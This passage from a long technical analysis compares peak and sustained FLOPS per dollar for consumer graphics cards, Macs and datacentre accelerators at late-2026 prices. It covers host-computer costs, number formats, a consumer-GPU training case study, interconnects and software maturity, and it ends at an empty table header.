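| 32 GB of DDR5 memory | $660 |
| 1 TB drive | $200 |
| Power supply | $145 |
| Motherboard, case and cooling (assumed) | $350 |
| **Total** | **$1,655** |

Memory is the largest item by far, at 40% of the total. The power-supply price is the value of the unit that came free with the $4,999 Zotac card, and a 5090 may need a more expensive one.

The second way is to subtract a card's price from that of a finished computer. On 25 November, GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* gave $2,800 as the lowest price for a complete machine with that card. Subtracting $1,199 for the card leaves $1,601. The close match with the parts list is partly luck, since the parts prices are from August and the computer's price includes the builder's profit, but $1,600 is a reasonable working figure for a host with one card.

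The host computer adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap card than an expensive one. It adds 133% to the cost of an RTX 5070 Ti and 24% to the cost of an RTX 5090. The 5090 alone costs 5.5 times as much as the 5070 Ti, but a complete computer with a 5090 costs only 2.9 times as much as one with a 5070 Ti ($8,200 against $2,800). A 5090 can therefore look like poor value when card prices are compared, but much better value when the price of the whole computer is used. Putting a second card in the same host can also improve value, because the two cards share the host's cost.

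### Memory upgrades and the price of a Mac

Apple sells Macs through its own shops at list price, so list and street prices are nearly the same, and the price always covers a complete computer. The difficulty is choosing which configuration to price.

The Mac Studio that Apple announced in August 2026 starts at $2,499 with an M5 Max, and at $5,499 with an M5 Ultra and 96 GB of memory. Upgrading the Ultra to 256 GB costs another $4,000, for a total of $9,499. The extra memory doesn't increase the GPU's FLOPS, so the upgrade cuts FLOPS per dollar by 42%. Someone whose model needs 200 GB would still be right to buy it, because the model wouldn't fit in 96 GB.

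Apple's memory upgrade works out at $25 per gigabyte. Ordinary DDR5 cost about $21 per gigabyte in August, and buyers of the RTX 5060 Ti paid $34 per gigabyte for extra graphics memory, so Apple's charge is not unusually high at 2026 prices.

The starting price also buys only an entry-level chip, which has fewer GPU cores than the 40 or 80 that Apple advertises. In the previous Mac Studio, the entry-level M4 Max had 32 of 40 cores and the entry-level M3 Ultra had 60 of 80. If the new models follow the same pattern, the $2,499 machine would peak at about 51 TFLOPS, compared with an estimated 64 for the full M5 Max, and the $5,499 machine at about 95, compared with 127 for the full M5 Ultra. Dividing the full chip's speed by the starting price would then overstate FLOPS per dollar by 25% for the M5 Max and by a third for the M5 Ultra.

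Memory bandwidth can also be lower on the cheaper chip. The M4 Max had 410 GB/s with the 32-core GPU and 546 GB/s with the 40-core GPU. Apple lists the M5 Max at "up to" 614 GB/s.

A Mac is hard to compare with a bare graphics card by subtracting the cost of everything except the GPU, because nobody sells those parts separately. The processor, the GPU and its matrix units are on the same chip package, the memory is fixed beside them, and Apple sets prices only for whole configurations.

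Apple's upgrade prices give the cost of an extra 160 GB, but not of the first 96 GB. If the M5 Ultra's base memory is valued at Apple's $25 per gigabyte, the rest of the machine costs $3,099. At the DDR5 price, the rest costs about $3,500. Either amount includes a case, a power supply and storage as well as a fast processor.

A MacBook Pro's price includes a battery, as well as a screen and keyboard that a Mac Studio buyer has to get separately or already owns. The two machines can therefore have different FLOPS per dollar even with the same M5 Max chip.

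One defensible method is to divide by the whole price and compare the Mac with a whole PC. Another, for people who would buy a Mac anyway, is to count only the difference in price between the model they would otherwise have chosen and the one they need for machine learning. An M5 Ultra buyer who needs 96 GB for video editing and 256 GB for language models would count only the $4,000 difference. That $4,000 buys no extra FLOPS, so the second method is useful for deciding on a purchase but not for ranking hardware.

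### New or used

Used cards can be cheaper than new ones, but their prices also rose in 2026. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) covers six weeks of eBay tracking to September. Used card prices rose 5.7% overall, with the RTX 5080 and AMD's older Radeon RX 7900 XTX each up 27%.

For some graphics cards, the used price is almost the only one available. Nvidia no longer makes the RTX 4090, whose 24 GB of memory still suits many AI models, and Tom's Hardware warned in its price tracker that cards still for sale were likely to be second-hand or worn by cryptocurrency mining. A used card has the same peak FLOPS as a new one, so its lower price gives it a better ratio, but it usually has no warranty and less of its working life left. A calculation of total operations per dollar should therefore assume a shorter lifetime for a used card. Resale value favours new cards,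 because their owners recover part of the price when they sell them.

### Datacentre accelerators

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its datacentre chips. Large customers negotiate prices that depend on how many chips they order and when. Many users never pay a purchase price because they rent by the hour.

Epoch AI has estimated typical prices from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders. When it has only a range, it takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest prices. Its figures for the H100 are $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. They cover only the accelerator card or module.

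For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Epoch AI gives performance per dollar relative to an H100, from which anyone can work backwards to a price. It measures performance by Total Processing Performance, which is about 15,800 for the H100 and 60,000 for the Blackwell Ultra chip in a GB300 (15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, times 4 bits). Epoch AI puts the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar at the 2025 price:

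**GB300 price ≈ $26,000 × (60,000 ÷ 15,800) ÷ 2.33 ≈ $42,000 per GPU**

The same calculation gives about $37,000 for the earlier GB200, which has a peak of 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Both figures are only as reliable as Epoch AI's estimates, which use a single price for each Blackwell chip and ignore later price changes.

Prices for Google's TPUs need more caution. Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, since Google built the chips mainly for its own use and for rental. Working backwards gives about $4,100 for the TPU v6e, which peaks at 918 trillion BF16 operations per second, but no outside customer could have bought one at that price. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, but Epoch AI's data don't yet include those sales.

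Besides the module, a buyer needs a server with its own processors and memory, and a large installation also needs network equipment, power and cooling. The price of a module is comparable with that of a bare graphics card, while the price of a complete server is comparable with that of a complete PC or Mac. Comparing a $26,000 H100 module with a complete Mac Studio would understate the cost of using the H100.

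### Matching the dates

Using prices from different years can make a comparison badly wrong. An H100 at its 2025 price costs 13 times as much as an RTX 5090 at list price, but only 3.9 times as much as an RTX 5090 at its November 2026 street price. Older comparisons of consumer and datacentre hardware mostly assume a ratio close to 13.

GPU prices may rise further. Leaked supply-chain figures in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) pointed to rises of up to about $500 for versions of the RTX 5090 and $370 to $420 for the RTX 5080, following increases by AMD. These are reports from card makers and wholesalers in China, and Black Friday sales partly offset the rises in the United States. The lowest price Kampman (2026) could find for an RTX 5070 in *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* was $839 on 27 November, against a median of $900 in August.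 Mac prices need dates as well, since Apple raised them in June 2026 and a figure from the spring may be too low.

The calculations that follow use these prices unless they state another. Every price is in US dollars before sales tax.

| Hardware | List price | Price to use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, card | $1,999 | $6,599 | 15 November 2026 |
| RTX 5080, card | $999 | $2,200 | October 2026 |
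| RTX 5070 Ti, card | $749 | $1,199 (sale) | 23 November 2026 |
| RTX 5070, card | $549 | $839 (sale) | 27 November 2026 |
| RX 9070 XT, card | $599 | $719 | August 2026 |
| Host computer for one card | none | $1,600 (estimate) | November 2026 |
| Complete PC with RTX 5090 | none | $8,200 (estimate) | November 2026 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max, entry model | $2,499 | $2,499 | August 2026 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 96 GB | $5,499 | $5,499 | August 2026 |
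| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 256 GB | $9,499 | $9,499 | August 2026 |
| H100, module only | none | $26,000 (estimate) | 2025 |
| GB300, per GPU, module only | none | $42,000 (derived) | 2025 |

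## Working out peak FLOPS per dollar for current hardware

Every figure in the main table below counts dense BF16 operations with running totals in FP32. Apple's chips run FP16 instead, on the assumption that their BF16 speed is the same. If the speed is in trillions of FLOPS and the price in thousands of dollars, the quotient comes out directly in billions of FLOPS per dollar. For an RTX 5090 card at its mid-November price:

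**209.5 ÷ 6.599 = 31.7 billion FLOPS per dollar**

The same card in a complete $8,200 PC gives 209.5 ÷ 8.2 = 25.5. The same calculation applies to the other Nvidia cards, using peak FLOPS from Nvidia's white paper.

### Machines that need an extra step

**GB200.** Nvidia's headline figure for this datacentre Blackwell chip is 10,000 TFLOPS in FP4. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of online presentations, lists the closely related B200 at about 9,000 TFLOPS in FP4 and 2,250 in BF16, a quarter of the FP4 speed. Applying the same ratio to the GB200 gives 2,500 TFLOPS in BF16, or 68 billion FLOPS per dollar at about $37,000 per GPU.

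The same shortcut fails for the newer GB300. A quarter of its 15,000 FP4 TFLOPS is 3,750, and its 640 Tensor Cores would need to run at about 2.9 GHz to reach that in BF16, whereas the GB200's figure implies only 1.9 GHz. Nvidia seems to have sped up only FP4, so the GB200 is the safer choice for a BF16 table.

Notebookcheck reports that the $2,499 Mac Studio has a 32-core GPU, 36 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. At an estimated 1,024 FLOP per core per clock cycle and a clock speed of 1.46 to 1.75 GHz, its peak is 48 to 57 TFLOPS, or 19 to 23 billion FLOPS per dollar. The $5,499 M5 Ultra model would reach 90 to 108 TFLOPS if it has 60 GPU cores.

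**M6 Mac mini.** Bergach measured 19.6 TFLOPS on the M6, so its peak is at least that high. Twelve cores at 1.75 GHz would give 21.5 TFLOPS. T3's *New Apple Mac Studio goes straight to M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (2026) lists the mini at £899 in Britain. The article lists each Mac Studio at the same number of pounds and dollars, so $899 is a reasonable guess for the mini's American price.

The table uses an assumed price of $4,000 for a MacBook Pro with the 32-core M5 Max. Readers with an actual quote can divide 48 and 57 by that price instead.

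**Radeon RX 9070 XT.** PC Gamer's *GPU prices absolutely are on their way up* lists 4,096 shader cores and a boost clock of 2.97 GHz. Without dual issue, the cores reach 4,096 × 2 × 2.97 billion = 24.3 TFLOPS in FP32. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the card's matrix units.

The whole-system column adds $1,600 for the host computer to the price of each graphics card. For the datacentre chips, it adds 25% to 50% of the price of the modules to cover the rest of the server. This is a rough guess that leaves out networking between servers.

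| Machine | Peak (TFLOPS) | List price | Late-2026 price | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 105 | 32 | 26 |
| RTX 5080 | 112.6 | 113 | 51 | 30 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 87.9 | 117 | 73 | 31 |
| RTX 5070 | 61.7 | 112 | 74 | 25 |
| RX 9070 XT | over 24 | over 40 | over 33 | over 10 |
| H100 | 990 | none | 38 (2025 price) | 25–30 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | none | 68 (2025 price) | 45–54 |
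| Mac Studio, M5 Max, 32 cores | 48–57 | | | 19–23 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 60 cores | 90–108 | | | 16–20 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 32 cores | 48–57 | | | 12–14 |
| Mac mini, M6, 12 cores | 20–22 | | | 22–24 |

The last three columns are in billions of FLOPS per dollar. The Macs appear only in the last one because Apple sells them only as complete computers.

At list price, Nvidia's four consumer cards are within 12% of each other in FLOPS per dollar. At late-2026 prices, the best of them delivers 2.3 times as many FLOPS per dollar as the worst. Including the price of the host computer narrows the gap again. In the last column, every desktop machine and server falls between 16 and 31, except the GB200 and the AMD card, whose figure is only a minimum.

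Differences of less than about a fifth in this table are best treated as ties. Nvidia's peaks assume the official boost clock, but Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* cites a maximum of 2.91 GHz in testing of the RTX 5090. That clock would raise the card's peak FLOPS per dollar at the November price from 32 to 38, though heavy matrix work probably keeps the clock below its maximum.

### How the RTX 5090 lost its lead

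At list price, an RTX 5090 offers 2.8 times as many FLOPS per dollar as an H100. The RTX 5090's speed hasn't changed since launch, so it has fallen in the ranking only because its price has risen.

| RTX 5090 price | When | Billion FLOPS per dollar | Relative to H100 | Relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 | January 2025, list | 105 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| $2,500 | November 2025 | 84 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
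| $3,500 | Early 2026 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| $5,000 | 1 September 2026 | 42 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| $6,599 | 15 November 2026 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $9,500 | 14 September 2026, highest asking price | 22 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The prices for November 2025 and early 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* (2026).

The card matches an H100 module's peak FLOPS per dollar at a price of 209.5 ÷ 990 × $26,000, or about $5,500, and a GB200's at about $3,100. It was therefore better value than either datacentre chip until late 2025, and has been worse than the GB200 since early 2026.

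The datacentre prices are from 2025, and the memory shortage may have raised them too. At its November price, the RTX 5090 would match the H100 in peak FLOPS per dollar if an H100 now cost about $31,200, 20% more than in 2025. That could easily have happened, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. The GB200's lead is more secure, because its price would have to double for the RTX 5090 to match it.

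Datacentre figures also depend heavily on who is buying. A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100, according to Epoch AI's data, which works out to 224 billion FLOPS per dollar, nearly six times the H100's figure. An outside customer would pay more. Part of the H100's price is Nvidia's margin, and part pays for fast memory and NVLink, which FLOPS per dollar doesn't measure.

### The same cards in FP32 and FP4

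The number format affects the ranking as much as the price does. This table uses the prices for bare cards and modules from the late-2026 column.

| Hardware | FP32, shader cores | BF16 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti | 37 | 73 | 586 |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 32 | 254 |
| H100 | 2.6 | 38 | no FP4 (76 in FP8) |
| GB200 | about 2 | 68 | 270 |

The GB200's FP32 figure is an estimate. The B200 does 40 TFLOPS in FP64, a 64-bit format, and runs FP64 at half its FP32 rate, which implies about 80 TFLOPS in FP32.

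An RTX 5090 has six times as many FP32 FLOPS per dollar as an H100, but fewer in BF16. Compared with the GB200, it has seven times as many in FP32, half as many in BF16 and almost as many in FP4. The consumer cards gain most from FP4 because their half-speed limit doesn't apply to it.

The FP32 column matters mainly to people with scientific or older code that needs full FP32 precision.

### Whether a Mac can come out ahead

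At November prices, the M5 Max Mac Studio has 27% to 39% fewer FLOPS per dollar than a complete PC with an RTX 5070 Ti, and 10% to 25% fewer than one with an RTX 5090. At the top of Apple's range, it is close to the RTX 5090 PC, and the M6 Mac mini is even closer.

The Mac delivers more peak FLOPS per dollar than an RTX 5090 PC if the card's price is high enough. At October's card price of $9,400, a complete PC would cost about $11,000 and deliver 19 billion FLOPS per dollar, the same as the lowest estimate for the M5 Max. Using the middle estimate of 51 TFLOPS for the Mac, the two deliver equal FLOPS per dollar when the card costs about $8,700.

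It is harder for the M5 Max to beat the cheaper cards. TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up* reported in November that the RTX 5070 Ti might reach $2,000 and the RTX 5080 $3,000. At those prices, complete PCs with these cards would deliver 24 to 25 billion FLOPS per dollar, still slightly more than the best estimate for the M5 Max.

Other ways of pricing the Mac don't change the result much. At the education price of $2,299 (RedShark News, 2026), the M5 Max model's range rises to 21–25 billion FLOPS per dollar. If the $5,499 M5 Ultra turned out to have all 80 GPU cores, it would reach 22–26 billion, about the same as the RTX 5090 PC. Memory and storage upgrades lower the ratio. The most expensive Mac Studio costs $18,299, according to T3, and even with 80 cores it would have fewer than 8 billion FLOPS per dollar.

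Apple beats the datacentre chips in FP32 FLOPS per dollar. The M5 Max Mac Studio delivers about 5 billion, roughly twice as many as an H100 module, and its price covers the whole computer. However, using an H100 this way would leave its Tensor Cores idle, and an RTX 5070 Ti PC delivers 16 billion.

Someone who needs a Mac anyway can count only the extra cost of a faster one. Going from the M6 mini to the M5 Max Studio adds about $1,600 and 31 TFLOPS, or 20 billion FLOPS per dollar. Someone who already owns a suitable desktop can get 73 billion FLOPS per dollar by adding an RTX 5070 Ti. Apple is therefore not the best of the three kinds of machine on peak FLOPS per dollar under any reasonable combination of format and price, and the argument for buying it has to be its memory capacity.

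### Which rankings hold

The RTX 5070 Ti offers more peak FLOPS per dollar than the RTX 5090 at list price, at street price and as a complete PC, in each of FP32, BF16 and FP4. Its lead at list price is only 12%, so the strong evidence comes from the street-price and complete-PC figures. Those figures depend on the card's $1,199 sale price. If that price rose to about $1,840 and the RTX 5090 stayed at $6,599, complete PCs with either card would be equally good value.

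Putting two cards in one host improves the cheaper card's relative value. Two RTX 5070 Ti cards in a $1,600 host would give 44 billion FLOPS per dollar, while two RTX 5090s would give 28 billion. The real figures would be slightly lower, since a two-card machine needs a larger power supply and a suitable motherboard.

The GB200 has about 1.8 times the H100's peak FLOPS per dollar in BF16, and a larger advantage for work that can use FP4. Among the Macs, the M6 mini and the M5 Max Studio have roughly equal FLOPS per dollar. The M5 Ultra is faster and has more memory, but its FLOPS per dollar is no better.

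The comparison between consumer cards and datacentre accelerators is much less settled. At list price, consumer cards offer far more BF16 FLOPS per dollar. In late 2026, the RTX 5070 Ti roughly matches the GB200 when both are priced without a host, but a complete GB200 server does better than a complete single-card PC. Whether the RTX 5090 or the H100 is ahead varies from month to month.

The AMD card's ranking is very uncertain because it depends on how fast its matrix units run. At $719, they would need to reach about 53 TFLOPS, 2.2 times the ordinary FP32 rate, for the card to match the RTX 5070 Ti in FLOPS per dollar, counting only the price of each card. At that speed, a complete AMD PC would also match the best estimate for the M5 Max Mac Studio. AMD could plausibly reach it, since the matrix units on Nvidia's consumer cards run at twice the ordinary FP32 rate and Apple's at about four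 times. If the AMD card now costs closer to $860, it would need 63 TFLOPS to match the RTX 5070 Ti.

### Common mistakes

**Mixing number formats.** In dense BF16, the RTX 5090 offers slightly less peak performance per dollar than the H100. Its advertised 3,352 "AI TOPS" is an FP4 figure that assumes sparsity. Dividing that figure by the card's $6,599 price gives 508 billion operations per second per dollar, which makes it look 13 times as good as the H100, whose BF16 figure is 38 billion.

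An RTX 5070 Ti card at $1,199 has 3.6 times as many FLOPS per dollar as an M5 Max Mac Studio, which is a complete computer. Including the price of the rest of the PC reduces the ratio to 1.5.

Using prices from different months can distort the comparison. The price of the cheapest Mac Studio rose from $1,999 in 2025 to $2,499, which Thurrott's *Apple’s Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max* attributes to the memory and storage shortage. Dividing the new model's 51 TFLOPS by the old price gives 26 billion FLOPS per dollar, the same as a PC with an RTX 5090 at its November price, and hides the Mac's deficit of about 20%. Using an old price for the GPU causes a larger error, since an RTX 5090 at its November 2025 price appears to offer 2.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the same card did a year later.

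## Adjusting for training and image generation

Training a model and generating images both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so arithmetic usually limits their speed. Peak FLOPS per dollar therefore predicts the cost of these jobs better than the cost of most others. But utilisation varies between machines, so a fair comparison needs a correction:

**Sustained FLOPS per dollar = peak FLOPS × utilisation ÷ price**

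The formula assumes that the job fits in memory and that chips working together can exchange data fast enough. A buyer has to check both separately.

### Estimating utilisation from training speed

A model's size and training speed give an estimate of utilisation. Running one token through a network takes about two FLOP per weight. The backward pass, which traces the errors back to the weights, takes about four more, so training takes about six FLOP per weight per token.

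A model with 2 billion weights takes about 12 billion FLOP per token to train. A card that trains it on 10,000 tokens a second does 120 TFLOPS of useful work, which is 57% of the RTX 5090's BF16 peak.

### A language model trained on RTX 5090s

In the Puro-2B project at Tsinghua University (August 2026), Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion weights from scratch on consumer cards. They used 1.4 trillion tokens and put the compute cost at about $6,900. The model averaged 57.8% across 15 benchmarks, between Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B (55.1%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7%).

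| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 |
| Sustained speed per card | 238 TFLOPS | 192 TFLOPS |
| Utilisation | 73% | 59% |
| Compute cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |

The utilisation figures use a peak of 327 TFLOPS, which reflects the run's mix of FP8 and BF16. The six-FLOP rule gives 243 TFLOPS per card for Phase 1, within about 2% of the speed the team logged.

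Utilisation fell in Phase 2 because the cards spent more of their time communicating. After each training step, they combine their gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted. The team kept the amount of text per step constant, so a step took about 13 seconds on 24 cards and 4 seconds on 96, but the gradients stayed the same size. Training therefore ran only 3.2 times as fast on four times as many cards. Staying with 24 cards would have saved about $1,000 but lengthened Phase 2 from 7 days to 23.

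In a test with a 1.7-billion-weight model, FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast as BF16, although the card's peak speed is twice as high in FP8. The gain was smaller because some of the work stays in BF16, converting between formats takes time, and faster multiplication leaves the card waiting for memory more often. FP8 also made the model slightly less accurate. Luo and colleagues estimate that 2% more training would make up for this, which leaves a net speedup of 1.34 times.

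Reaching 73% also took skilled work. The network's last layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, needs as much computation as several ordinary layers, so the team assigned fewer ordinary layers to the cards that handle it. A buyer who runs standard software without such tuning can expect a lower figure.

### Checking the Puro-2B cost table

Luo and colleagues chose the RTX 5090 after comparing how many operations each GPU can perform at peak speed per dollar of running time.

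| GPU | BF16 peak (TFLOPS) | Price per hour | ExaFLOP per dollar, BF16 | ExaFLOP per dollar, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | $1.79 | 0.63 | not supported |
| H200 | 989.5 | $4.00 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | $1.89 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | $0.31 | 2.43 | 4.87 |

The A100 is the datacentre generation before the H100, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. By this table, the RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200. The whole training run achieved about 2.4 exaFLOP per dollar, the same as the card's BF16 peak, because the speedup from FP8 made up for imperfect utilisation.

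However, the table mixes two kinds of price. The $4.00 for the H200 is a market rental rate, which has to cover the rental company's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. The $0.31 for the RTX 5090 is the team's own cost of hardware and electricity, spread over five years of continuous use. The team used its own cost because Nvidia's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most public rental platforms, though some private providers confirmed similar rates.

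Pricing an H100 on the same ownership basis reverses the result. In *Towards Training Private LLMs*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) put a complete server with eight H100s at around $300,000. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, that comes to $0.86 per GPU per hour. Electricity adds about $0.12 if each GPU and its share of the server draw 1.2 kW at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

The RTX 5090's hourly rate also needs updating for late-2026 prices. The highest asking price in September was $7,500 above list, which would add $0.17 an hour if spread over five years.

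| GPU and price basis | Cost per hour | ExaFLOP per dollar, BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, owned, as published | $0.31 | 2.4 |
| RTX 5090, owned, card costs $7,500 more | $0.48 | 1.6 |
| H200, rented | $4.00 | 0.9 |
| H100, rented | $3.25 | 1.1 |
| H100, owned | $0.98 | 3.6 |

Owning RTX 5090s is cheaper than renting datacentre chips even at the highest card price, provided the cards stay busy for five years. But an owned H100 delivers 1.5 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an RTX 5090 at the published rate, and 2.3 times as much at the higher one. Most of the consumer card's advantage in the original table therefore comes from comparing owned cards with rented chips.

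The $7,500 adjustment is probably too harsh. A rate of $0.31 an hour adds up to about $13,200 per card over five years, twice the card's November price, so it probably already covers a card bought above list price and part of a server. Using the $8,200 PC from the earlier price comparison would lower the RTX 5090's hourly cost and bring the card close to the H100.

Another group would need to spend more than $6,900. Buying 96 cards at $6,599 each would cost about $634,000. A lab that wanted only this one model would do better to rent H100s. With the same mix of FP8 and BF16 at 70% utilisation, the job would take about 4,300 GPU-hours and cost $14,000.

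The total covers only the final run and leaves out data preparation, failed and exploratory runs, evaluation and salaries, along with processors, storage and networking. It also excludes a set of experiments on how performance changes with budget, in which the team continued training from the end of Phase 1 five more times, on 60 billion to 961 billion tokens of randomly ordered data. Those runs processed 1.86 trillion tokens in total, which would cost about $9,800 at the Phase 2 rate, more than the headline figure.

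### Memory and links between chips

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With AdamW, a common method for adjusting the weights, each weight takes 16 bytes in FP32: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages. A model with 2 billion weights therefore fills an RTX 5090's 32 GB, leaving no room for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Luo and colleagues split each copy of their model across two cards in Phase 1 and four in Phase 2. Lower precision reduces the memory needed, and so does LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

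The link speed a team needs depends on how it splits the work between cards. In data parallelism, each copy of the model handles different text, and the copies exchange gradients once per step. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a different set of layers and passes its results to the next card. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices between cards, which must exchange data within every layer.

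The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, so Luo and colleagues used data and pipeline parallelism instead of tensor parallelism. They still relied on modified drivers, which Nvidia does not support. With these, 24 cards combined data at about 20 GB/s, compared with 9 GB/s on the standard drivers. Utilisation is therefore likely to be lower on the standard drivers, especially with many cards. The team does not claim that its recipe would work for much larger models, for which datacentre chips with NVLink have a clearer advantage.

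Macs have even slower links. Huang and colleagues connected Mac Studios with Thunderbolt 5 and measured about 20 gigabits a second per cable, a quarter of the nominal speed. Six cables between two machines reached about 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 GB/s. The team then wrote software that sent data over several cables at once and exchanged gradients while the GPU was still computing the backward pass. This raised the speed of four Macs from 571 tokens a second to 936, or 3.5 times the speed of one Mac. Thunderbolt can therefore support fine-tuning on a few Macs, but only with specialised software.

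### Training on a Mac

*Profiling Apple Silicon Performance for ML Training* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2025) compared three Macs, with M2 Pro, M2 Max and M2 Ultra chips, with four Nvidia cards ranging from an 8 GB Quadro RTX 4000 to a 48 GB RTX A6000. The team timed the forward and backward passes while training or fine-tuning versions of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, and GPT-2, an early language model. These versions had between 0.77 and 1.56 billion weights.

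The Macs were slower when the model fitted in the Nvidia card's memory, and the team advises buyers to expect a Mac to run at a third to a quarter of the speed of a similarly priced Nvidia GPU. But GPT-2 XL needs about 24 GB before counting intermediate results, so the 24 GB RTX 4090 had to keep part of the job in the computer's main memory and ran more slowly than the M2 Ultra.

Feng and colleagues traced most of the gap to 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Tensor Cores made matrix multiplication much faster in FP16 than in FP32, but Apple's MLX library gained only 20% to 30%, and PyTorch on a Mac gained almost nothing. FP16 sped up the main operation of the backward pass five- to sixfold on Nvidia's cards and twofold on Apple's chips.

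They also found two smaller causes. The Macs loaded data into memory gradually during training, which triggered a growing number of page faults, interruptions in which the operating system has to make a piece of memory available. Starting a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, also took 0.148 milliseconds on the M2 Ultra, compared with 0.0036 milliseconds on the RTX 4090. A training step with 1,000 kernels could therefore lose up to 0.15 seconds on the Mac, which would be about 5% of the 2.7-second step in one GPT-2 test.

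The team recommended that Apple add dedicated FP16 hardware, which the M5's Neural Accelerators now provide, but independent training tests of M5 chips are still hard to find. Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra* reports Apple's claim that the M5 Ultra trains up to 3.3 times as fast as the M3 Ultra in CopyCat, a visual-effects tool that learns to repeat an artist's edit across a shot. The M5 Ultra's peak is 4.3 to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's, so the new chip used a smaller share of its peak in this test than the old one did.

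The M3 Ultra's own utilisation can be estimated from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen3-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights. On passages of 2,048 tokens, four M3 Ultras processed 1,210 tokens a second, or about 300 each. By the six-FLOP rule, each was doing about 16 TFLOPS, or 58% of its FP32 peak of 28.3. Without the time lost to communication, the figure might be 65%. Scaling these figures by Apple's CopyCat result suggests that an M5 Ultra would reach roughly 42% to 50% of its FP16 peak in training. The estimate is rough because it combines two quite different jobs.

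Huang and colleagues also ran the job on a single H100, which processed 1,045 tokens a second, but it was almost certainly training in FP32, with its Tensor Cores idle. That speed is equivalent to about 56 TFLOPS, which is 84% of the H100's FP32 peak and 6% of its BF16 peak. At their prices of $10,000 for a Mac and $30,000 for an H100 card, the measured speeds make the two about equally good value. At half its BF16 peak, the H100 would process about 9,000 tokens a second, and the Macs would be much worse value.

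The Mac's advantage in this study is memory. A single M3 Ultra with 512 GB could fine-tune the model on passages of 17,408 tokens, at 264 tokens a second. The team calculated that passages of about 16,000 tokens need at least 215 GB, far more than the H100's 80 GB. An organisation that has to train on long documents without splitting them could reasonably choose the Mac despite its lower speed.

### Software

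A GPU's matrix units work only when a kernel uses them, so software can leave much of a chip's peak performance unused. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free library that passes each operation to a lower layer of software. On Nvidia hardware that layer is CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and developers have been writing fast kernels for it since 2007. On a Mac, PyTorch uses a newer layer called the Metal backend, or MPS. MLX is a separate library that Apple designed for its own chips.

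In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka trained and fine-tuned a language model with 355 million weights on an M4 Pro Mac mini, an A100 and an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a recent Nvidia GPU. Both Nvidia machines were significantly faster than the Mac. In a separate text-generation test, he could not use PyTorch's compiler, which combines many small operations into fewer, faster kernels, on the Mac's GPU. He described the Metal backend as improving but "still not on par with CUDA".

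Tests disagree on whether MLX is faster than PyTorch on a Mac. Feng and colleagues found that MLX took 16% to 20% less time per training step on a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. Carlsmith's *How much faster does a small GPT train* tested much smaller models on an M1 Max and found MLX faster only on the smallest, with PyTorch pulling ahead as the models grew. The M1 Max test is more recent, so improvements to PyTorch may explain part of the difference. Timing both frameworks would give a buyer a better measure of a Mac's speed.

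Carlsmith also separated the effect of software from that of hardware. Moving a small model from MATLAB on the M1 Max's CPU to PyTorch on its GPU made training 7.7 times as fast. Switching to PyTorch on the CPU accounted for a factor of 3.7, and then moving to the GPU accounted for a factor of 2.1.

Software for the newest chips is the least mature. Waschkowski and colleagues explain that the usual checks for new features do not detect the M5's Neural Accelerators, so software written for older chips can run on an M5 without using them. Their kernels process prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp on the same M5 Pro. Apple says MLX can use the accelerators only on macOS 26.2 or later.

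Nvidia's new cards have had similar problems. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) found that an RTX 5090 took 18 milliseconds to produce the first token of an answer, compared with 8 on the older RTX 4090. It attributes this to software that Nvidia was still optimising for the new design. These tests measured inference, but training depends on the same kind of kernels and needs extra ones for the backward pass.

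### Corrected ratios for training

The table below applies these utilisation figures to the earlier peak ratios for complete systems. All ratios are in billions of BF16 FLOPS per dollar at late-2026 prices, except that the H100 ratio uses its 2025 price and the Mac ratios use FP16.

| Machine | Peak | Utilisation | Sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
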